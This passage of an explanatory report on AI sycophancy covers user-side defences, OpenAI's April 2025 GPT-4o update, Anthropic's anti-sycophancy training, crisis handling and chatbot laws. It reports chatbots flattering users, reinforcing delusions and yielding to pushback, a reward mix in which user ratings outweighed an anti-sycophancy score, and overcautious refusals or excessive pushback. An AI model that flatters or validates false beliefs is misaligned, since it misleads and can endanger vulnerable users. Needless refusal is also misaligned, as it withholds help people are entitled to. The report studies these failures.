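One explanation is that people didn't take the disclaimer in, since 55 per cent of participants failed a question about it. However, leaving those people out did not change the result. The researchers also suspect that the wording was too general. The trial took place in October 2023, and none of the participants talked to the chatbot themselves. Everything the chatbot wrote was accurate, so a disclaimer that lowered trust would have made people's judgement worse, and the trial couldn't test whether a disclaimer helps people catch mistakes.

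A more specific warning did change how people saw the chatbot. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first stated only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

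Both warnings about agreement lowered trust in the chatbot, belief in its objectivity and willingness to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict, and people felt just as understood and cared for as they did without a warning. Fogg and Nass found a similar pattern with praise from a computer.

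The paper's title draws the contrast a little too sharply. With the strongest warning, participants' belief that they were right fell by 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity, and the margin of error allows for a fall of up to 0.20. The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about, so a modest benefit remains possible. The same warning had an estimated effect of almost zero on willingness to repair the conflict. Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the trial can't show how much influence the flattery had for a warning to remove. The researchers measured all outcomes straight after the chat.

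Disclaimers did better in a trial with right and wrong answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 Americans to answer two logic questions from the law school entrance test and count the beans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. For about a quarter of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know their full situation. On the logic questions, these people followed right advice more often and wrong advice less often than people who saw no reminder. This pattern didn't appear with the jars, and final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a reminder that never changes.

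Urging people more strongly to be suspicious may backfire. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes experiments in which people sorted images of geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

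The simplest banner in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, "This chatbot is AI, not human", had no detectable effect on anything they measured. Cheng and colleagues got a similar result with an "AI" label.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health communication and media, argue in the journal Trends in Cognitive Sciences that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot could do harm. Some people get comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human, so a reminder may hurt most when they are loneliest. In University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo says the most extreme danger is that someone might think of leaving this reality to join the chatbot in its own. She points to a young person who died by suicide and had expressed that wish in a final message. The two researchers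 also suggest that people who are reminded may disclose more intimate things, without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer (WUWM, 2026).

This argument rests on related research and at least one tragic case, and nobody has tested it in a trial. The banner trial can't confirm or refute it, because the participants were ordinary adults discussing everyday conflicts and the researchers did not measure distress. A fixed banner may also feel quite different from a message that interrupts a conversation about being alone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders are probably less risky in less emotional conversations, and they want research on timing and wording. Until that research is done, the evidence gives little reason to expect bare reminders to help and some reason to be careful about using them with isolated users.

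### Displays of uncertainty

A disclaimer gives the same warning about every answer, whereas a display of uncertainty can flag the doubtful ones. The display is therefore better suited to helping people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, provided that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy and people understand the display.

Users can misunderstand confidence scores, which makes the scores less useful as warnings. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

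The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with a confidence label, a percentage, sources or no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how people viewed the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. That loss matters less than whether the indicators helped people tell right answers from wrong ones beforehand, because people no longer need a confidence label once they know the result. A general shift in trust doesn't establish that the indicators did so.

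Showing uncertainty in more detail can make people rely more on a model. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and showed them a model's answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on each uncertain word. The shading made people agree with the model more. The scores for each step made them search the web and open links less, as if the scores were a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

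The researchers calculated uncertainty differently for each display, so the level of detail may not be the only reason for the differences. Shading is also easy to misinterpret. A word can get a high uncertainty score merely because several synonyms would fit, while the words in a false sentence can get low scores. In the trial by Bo and colleagues, similar highlighting helped people resist wrong advice on the logic questions, but it also seemed to discourage them from following some correct advice.

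The best result for communicating uncertainty came from a study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which readers judged answers more accurately when the explanations stated the model's uncertainty in plain language.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

People who settle on their own answer first can compare it with the chatbot's. Bo and colleagues had all their participants do this. On the logic questions, participants were right 36.0 per cent of the time alone and 46.1 per cent after the chatbot's advice, but they could have reached 62.1 per cent by choosing the correct answer whenever either they or the chatbot had it. Because everyone answered first, the trial can't show what difference this made.

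An older experiment suggests that committing to an opinion before seeing an AI's verdict offers limited protection against being swayed by it. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) had 300 Americans rate how true ten health claims were, then gave them verdicts from a supposed AI fact-checker that was wrong half the time. More than half the people moved towards the verdict even when it came with no reason.

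Zana Buçinca and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They found that designs that made people think before using an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own decision first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least. Because the result combines several designs, it is only partial evidence for asking people to decide before they see the advice.

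Wanting to be right is not enough to protect people from an AI's mistakes. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People with access to the model got 9 per cent right, or 16 per cent when they were paid for accuracy, while people without AI got 27 per cent right. Some people with access would have been right if they hadn't asked the model. Writing down their own answer first would at least have given them a record of it.

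### AI-literacy lessons

The most encouraging result comes from a French school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 who attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They practised predicting whether a question would get a useful answer, judging the answer and trying again. Two days later, they and 40 pupils who had not attended did six science exercises with a chatbot. Each exercise came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out something important.

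Pupils from the workshop accepted the poor questions less often than the others did (51.5 per cent of the time, against 66.7) but accepted the good ones almost as often (74.4 against 79.2). They followed up the poor questions they had used about twice as often. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their own final answers were modestly better. They seem to have been better at telling good from poor rather than more distrustful in general, although the difference between good and poor questions was not significant for acceptance alone.

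The school assigned whole classes by timetable instead of at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. Two days is also short, and the workshop did not cover flattery or checking facts elsewhere. The study still suggests that practice teaches more than a page of text, though the Estonian students were older and had a different task.

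Shorter lessons can change what people plan to ask. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on 592 Australians without a university education. Both lowered people's intention to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions, from about 3.1 out of 5 to 2.4 with the animation and 2.7 with the images. Neither changed their plans for low-risk questions. However, the trial measured only intentions, and someone with chest pain at night may not act as they planned.

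Knowing more about AI can also come with false confidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that everyone in one study overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT's help, and that those who knew more about AI overestimated by more. This correlation doesn't show that lessons cause overconfidence, but a course should still test what people can do instead of asking whether they feel better informed.

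### Practice in spotting flattery

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tried to teach the skill directly. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then made a final choice. They did this twice before training and twice after. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 learned general tips for writing clear prompts, while 32 learned to leave their assumptions out, ask for criticism and demand evidence.

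After the second kind of training, the chatbot was much less likely to put a user's wrong items in the same positions the user had. It was no less likely to include those items somewhere in its advice, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. Before training, the chatbot had also mirrored this group more than the other, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway. The chatbot may have repeated users' mistakes because they were in the conversation, rather than to flatter them. If so, better prompting can't fully fix the problem once people have told the chatbot what they think.

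A different method, called inoculation, exposes people to weak versions of a bad argument so that they learn to answer stronger ones. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built a chatbot that presented misconceptions about topics such as exercise and binge drinking, then led the user to refute them. Each of the 61 people whose results they analysed went through four conditions: using the chatbot, reading an essay, writing rebuttals and having no preparation. After each one, they read a persuasive article full of misinformation.

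The misleading article lowered participants' certainty in the true claim by 0.5 points on a 15-point scale after the chatbot lesson, 1.62 after writing, 1.8 after reading and 2.18 without preparation. The difference between the chatbot and no preparation was significant, but an overall test of the four conditions was not. Counting from the start of the lesson, certainty fell by 1.35 points with the chatbot and only 0.54 with the essay, so the chatbot's advantage depends on the starting point. The article came immediately after the lesson, and nobody tested the effect later. Conversational inoculation is promising for health myths, but it is unknown whether it would help against flattery, because a flattered user hears only support and has no opponent to resist, unlike someone defending a true belief about dental hygiene.

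Some people learn to spot flattery without any training. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied the same Reddit discussions as *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*. Users became suspicious when the chatbot called every question "beautiful" or "excellent", or reversed its position as soon as they objected. Some tested it by submitting ideas they knew were bad, posing as a different person, or putting the same question to another model. Users responded to the flattery by rewriting their instructions, asking what they were overlooking, skipping the compliments or no longer discussing personal matters with AI.

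Users believe these tricks work, but the study did not test whether they lead to better judgements. It found that some users did not want the flattery to stop. By a rough word count, positive feelings about it made up 10 per cent of the discussion and negative feelings 9 per cent. People dealing with trauma or isolation valued the affirmation, and some credited it with saving their lives. Recognising the flattery can also be painful. One user lost all motivation for a project after realising that their confidence in it had come from ChatGPT's praise.

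### A procedure for checking an answer

Nobody has tested these five steps as a set. They take a few minutes, and they are most useful before a person acts on an answer.

1. Ask neutrally. The woman with the grey car could ask why a car might stand in the same street on three evenings, without adding that she feels watched. Researchers have tested this on models. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, in *Ask don't tell*, varied how users phrased the same content. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which published the work, reports that models became more sycophantic the more certain the user sounded, and that "I believe" drew more sycophancy than "the user believes". It has not been shown that people who ask neutrally end up with truer beliefs.

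2. Ask for the strongest opposing case. This is partly tested. The questioning chatbots in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues made people less certain, but less certainty is not the same as more accuracy. The user should look for a point that they can check and not judge by how persuasive the case sounds.

3. Retell the story from the other person's side. The man who quarrelled with his wife could open a new chat and describe the evening as she would, in the first person. If the chatbot sides with her as readily as it sided with him, neither verdict is worth much. This step follows from the mechanism and is untested. It also depends on his telling her side fairly.

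4. Name an outside test that could prove the belief wrong, and do so before asking. For the woman, it might be a neighbour who turns out to own the car. This too only follows from the mechanism. Another web search may not be enough, as the trial by Yazan and colleagues showed.

5. Take questions of worth to someone who knows you. Anthropic's own tips for users, as Noshin and colleagues list them, include talking to a person one trusts. No trial has tested this as a safeguard. The reason for it is that a friend has seen how someone behaves over years and could have thought badly of them. People whose relatives are cruel or absent may do better with a counsellor, a teacher or an old colleague.

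### What a friend or a teacher can do

Trials have not tested what friends do, so advice for a worried friend rests on individual cases and on experiments with chatbots. The experiments with conspiracy believers support using tailored evidence and a respectful tone, so a friend can ask to hear the whole idea, take its claims one at a time and agree on a test both would accept. Saying "it's only a machine" probably tells the person nothing new.

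The friend can also offer a second opinion from outside the conversation, as Gemini did for Allan Brooks. If the person has stopped sleeping, changed their medication or talked about dying or hurting someone, the friend should get medical or emergency help and leave the argument for later.

Teachers have better evidence to use. The French workshop fitted into two hours of an ordinary school day, and its central exercise needs only a chatbot and a task whose answer the teacher knows. Pupils predict whether a question will work, try it, judge the reply and improve the question. It makes sense to include plenty of correct replies and to count rejecting one as a mistake, so that pupils can't score well by distrusting everything. A teacher could also give the chatbot each side's account of a quarrel and let the class see whether it agrees with both. This exercise is untested, but it would give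 pupils a chance to notice the flattery themselves.

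## Changes to the systems and duties on their makers

Users and teachers can only work around a chatbot's behavior, while its maker can change it for everyone at once. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a fairly frank account of how it had unintentionally released a sycophantic model.

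### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

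Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main score gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. The training program combines the two:

total = w × main score + (1 − w) × users' rating

If w is 0.8, the candid reply scores 0.72 and the flattering reply scores 0.58. Lowering w to 0.6 puts the flattering reply ahead, 0.66 to 0.64, although neither reply has changed.

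None of OpenAI's checks before the launch measured sycophancy. Its automated tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat, and its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged their reaction by ratings, preferences and usage, so this test favoured much the same behaviour as the new training score. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the measurable results were good, and later said this was "the wrong call".

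The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let worries about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the model's measured results are good.

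The restored version wasn't safe for everyone either. Allan Brooks's delusion began on 6 May, a week after the rollback, and Eugene Torres asked ChatGPT about simulation theory the same month.

Many people still wanted to keep GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could be hundreds of thousands of people. The protests are good evidence that the users who made them were attached to the model, but they don't show whether it was good for them.

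### Training a model to agree less

Developers can also train against sycophancy directly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an attempt that began with about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them. The figure was 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality, where it is especially hard to say what counts as unduly agreeable. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

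People pushed back against Claude in 21 per cent of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15 per cent in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without. Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial training conversations, in which a user criticises Claude's first assessment or gives a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

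Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue from the opening part of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also did better on other kinds of personal guidance. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this came from the new training data, since much else had changed between the models. Claude also helped with every stage, from writing the practice replies to grading the results, and people checked only a small subset of the grades, so any kind of flattery that Claude tends to overlook could go undetected.

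Earlier tests, which Anthropic published in December 2025, show how much the starting point matters. In one, a Claude model played a troubling user over dozens of exchanges, another model graded the replies, and people checked some of the grades. The three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. These scores are relative, so readers can't tell from them how often the models failed.

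In a harder test, the models had to continue older conversations in which Claude might already have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5 per cent and Haiku 4.5 37 per cent. A language model tends to stay consistent with the earlier text in a conversation, which it treats as its own. Anthropic had not selected conversations that had definitely gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction, and Opus did not necessarily fail in the other 90 per cent. The result is still worrying for people who already have a delusion, because a model that behaves well in a new chat may not correct course in an existing one.

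### Declining to judge from one side

A chatbot can also decline to give a verdict that its information doesn't support. Anthropic describes a user who wanted Claude to praise their writing and eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from that writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a very flattering answer, but a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, declined because it had too little information. Another user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

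Opus 4.7 gave the second user a more useful answer than a refusal by keeping to what it could read, which was the texts and the conversation. It would have had much less basis for saying what the recipient thought of the texts. Anthropic chose these examples, and it acknowledges that transcripts don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

A chatbot can state how uncertain it is about factual questions, which helped readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. But a percentage would make little sense for a question such as whether somebody is a good person. Before answering, the chatbot would have to help the user work out what they mean by "good."

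### Breaks and referral to other people

OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and it moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. Its October 2025 announcement of these changes doesn't report whether anybody took a break, or whether those who did came back with a clearer view. Long conversations still need some safeguard, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists them among the areas where its protections needed strengthening. OpenAI later estimated that its newest models were over 95 per cent reliable in difficult long conversations, but it reports this result under self-harm and suicide, not delusions.

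Referral to human help is also best developed for suicide risk. When a small program detects that a Claude user may be at risk, a banner offers helplines through a network covering more than 170 countries. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages showing clear risk and in 86 per cent of longer test conversations. When it continued real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly, it responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent in the similar test of sycophancy.

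Those two tests used different selections of conversations, so the gap is not exact, but it is understandable. A person who mentions suicide needs help whatever else is true, and developers can train a model to offer it. But a woman who says her husband is controlling may be right, and sending her to a counsellor as if she were confused could do harm. Referral also helps only if people have someone to go to, and some told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional.

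### Who graded OpenAI's improvements

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance. It tested the update in three ways and got very different results.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies before the update, graded by software | 27% | 77% | 50% |
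| Acceptable replies after the update, graded by software | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Estimated fall in unacceptable replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, graded by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The software's figures come from difficult conversations that OpenAI chose because models tend to fail on them, so they are not failure rates for everyday use. In the first column, unacceptable replies fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a drop of 89 per cent. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o and found a drop of only 39 per cent. One would expect this comparison to show the larger improvement, because OpenAI had said that the original GPT-5 was already at least 25 per cent better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies.

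The clinicians may have read harder conversations or applied stricter standards. It may also matter that OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to define an acceptable reply, because a model can then do well by learning the guides. I trust the clinicians' figures more, although OpenAI recruited them and they agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 per cent of replies.

OpenAI also published a sample reply to a user who believes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The model tells him that no aircraft can do this, but leaves open what he saw in the sky. It then suggests a calming exercise and asks whether he would talk to a friend, a relative or a doctor. This reply is much better than agreeing with him, though it ends by inviting him to keep talking to the chatbot. The woman with the grey car would be harder to answer, because a model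 can't rule out that someone is watching her flat.

### Outside tests of delusions

Companies choose what to publish about their own models, so outside tests are valuable. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues tested each of eight models in 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns, in which a user's delusion gradually developed. On a scale where 0 meant challenging the delusion and 2 meant amplifying it, the models averaged 0.91. They suggested help or safety measures in about a third of the turns that called for them, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they suggested neither. They did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion, as real users often would.

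eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a role-play in which a character talked of "purifying" himself and his wife with fire. ChatGPT-5 did not challenge this at first, and suggested the emergency services only when the scenario escalated. One scripted character can't establish how often this happens, but it is a serious failure even if it is rare.

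More recent outside reviews of how chatbots handle crises are encouraging. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Claude offered crisis resources when testers mentioned self-harm, and held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that chatbots have become better at identifying suicide risk, according to the research group Transluce. The group plans to release its testing tools by the end of the year. Neither result shows how the newest models respond to someone who is calm, articulate and certain that the neighbours are spying on them.

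### One question answered three ways

In an invented case, a retired bus driver has spent 31 years compiling a dictionary of the dialect in three fishing villages. A publisher has just turned it down. He explains this to a chatbot and asks, "Is my life's work worthless?"

A flattering chatbot might reply, "Not at all. Your work is extraordinary, and very few people have that kind of dedication. The publisher failed to see its importance."

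A coldly dismissive one might reply: "Probably. A publisher has rejected it, few people speak the dialect, and most amateur dictionaries never find readers. It would be better to accept that and move on."

An honest and supportive system might reply, "I'm sorry about the letter. I can't tell you what the dictionary is worth, because I haven't seen it and I don't know what you wanted it to do. The publisher was mostly deciding whether it would sell. A dialect archive could probably tell you from twenty pages whether the dictionary records words that nobody else wrote down. What were you hoping for when you started? If you're also asking whether there is any point in going on, I hope you'll tell me and ring someone tonight."

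In both the flattering and the dismissive reply, the chatbot judges a dictionary it has never seen. The dismissive reply may sound more honest because it hurts, but it is based on no better evidence, and either reply could have been written about almost any unpublished book. In the honest reply, the chatbot separates what an archivist can check from what the man has to decide for himself, and asks about his aims before applying anyone's standard. His thirty-one years of work might have been well spent if he wanted to preserve the words, but less so if he mainly wanted readers.

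This reply also allows for the possibility that he is in danger, which is easy to miss in a question about a book. OpenAI's rules now require its models to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicidal thoughts. But if he pasted in twenty pages and the chatbot still refused to comment, the reply would become evasive. The chatbot should then tell him which entries are clear, which lack sources and what it can't judge. He might also prefer the flattering answer at two in the morning. Because these replies are invented, there is no evidence of which would leave him better off a month later.

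### What more candour costs

A model that disagrees more will sometimes disagree with people who are right. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises SycEval, a study in which researchers disputed models' answers to questions on mathematics and medicine. The models gave way in 58 per cent of cases, but SycEval counts a change to the correct answer as sycophancy too. It reports that models changed to a right answer in 43.5 per cent of cases and to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent. In that set-up, a model that never gave way would have lost about three useful corrections for every mistake it avoided. Objections that cited sources, which could look legitimate without being so, were the most likely to lead models to a wrong answer.

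Constant pushback can also be tiresome, and a man who mentions that he talks to his late wife at her grave doesn't need a lecture on what is real. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which probably explains why it did best at changing course, but testers sometimes found it excessive, and Anthropic reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary on OpenAI's changes, calls them good ideas. It accepts that OpenAI's models may need blunt rules, even if the rules make them somewhat robotic, but would object to many of the details if Anthropic applied them to Claude.

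Refusing to help can also do harm, particularly to someone with nowhere else to go. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to count needless refusals as failures alongside harmful replies. Otherwise, a chatbot could get a perfect safety score by sending everybody to a therapist. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude refused fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research. These tests used single messages, however, and a model can also be unhelpful by answering a personal question with only cautions.

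Users' preference for agreement gives companies a commercial reason not to make their chatbots more candid. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that some customers will object loudly to such a change, and the company may lose them to a competitor. However, the users in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did not want extra flattery.

Another objection is that adults may choose whom to trust. People consult astrologers and indulgent friends, and no law makes those advisers present the other side. This is a strong argument for letting someone ask for encouragement before a job interview and get it, but a much weaker defence of flattery that people haven't asked for and can't easily recognise. Brooks kept asking ChatGPT for an honest opinion, so respecting his choice would have meant giving him one.

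### What the laws require

Laws on chatbots have so far concentrated on companions, children and suicide. The table shows how far the main ones extend beyond that.

| Law | Applies from | General assistants | Flattery | Crisis response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Possibly, if they can act as companions | No duty | Protocol and referral |
| New York, AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Only if they meet all three conditions for a companion | No duty | Detection and referral |
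| China, interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Mostly excluded | Ban on excessive catering to users | Intervention and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
| European Union, AI Act | In stages from February 2025 | Yes | Only as part of harmful manipulation | No specific duty |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

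California's definition covers a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT could plausibly qualify. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, but people use ChatGPT for more than that.

New York's definition is narrower. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers only systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A general assistant that only answers what people ask would probably fall outside it. The law also excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

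Companies covered by the New York law must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help (New York State Legislature, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). They must also tell every user, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human (New York State Legislature, *Notifications*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue under the law (Mondaq, *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*).

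The notices are the least promising part of these laws. In the trial by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, a banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Brooks, who used his chatbot for 14 hours a day, would have seen New York's notice four or five times in that period. He already knew he was talking to a machine, but he needed to know that it would praise nearly anything he showed it.

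China's rules come closest to addressing that. They forbid providers to "excessively cater to users", encourage emotional dependence or damage people's real relationships, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They also forbid emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. Regulators will have to decide how much catering is excessive, and they could use the accompanying bans on political content to control chatbots' output for reasons unrelated to users' welfare.

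The Chinese rules apply to services that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that they exclude knowledge Q&A and work assistants without such interaction. The rules may therefore not cover a chatbot that wrongly confirms someone's suspicions while answering an ordinary question. If users show signs of dependence, providers must show them a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Fines reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a small sum for a large company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

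Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of these rules with the two American laws. Xin writes that the American approach lets adults decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their ties to other people. The approaches do differ, but California and New York also require companies to disclose that the chatbot isn't human.

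The European Union's AI Act applies to chatbots whether or not they are companions. From August 2026, under the Act's timetable, Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability in harmful ways. It is doubtful whether the ban on manipulation covers ordinary sycophancy, because a company whose chatbot learned to flatter from users' ratings could argue that it never used a purposefully manipulative technique.

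In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories addressed the subject more directly than the statutes do. They wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked for safeguards including independent audits. They also warned that existing consumer protection laws might apply, though the letter creates no new duty.

More state laws are coming. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026. Washington and Oregon have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck (2026) reports in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that these laws extend regulation to design and to techniques for keeping people engaged. Such rules address the causes of over-trust more directly than a crisis hotline does. But Washington's law excludes general virtual assistants, according to Hunton's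 *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. In September 2026 California added more protections for children, including limits on chatbot sessions, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have sought wording that would exempt some of their key products from these laws. In Congress, a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
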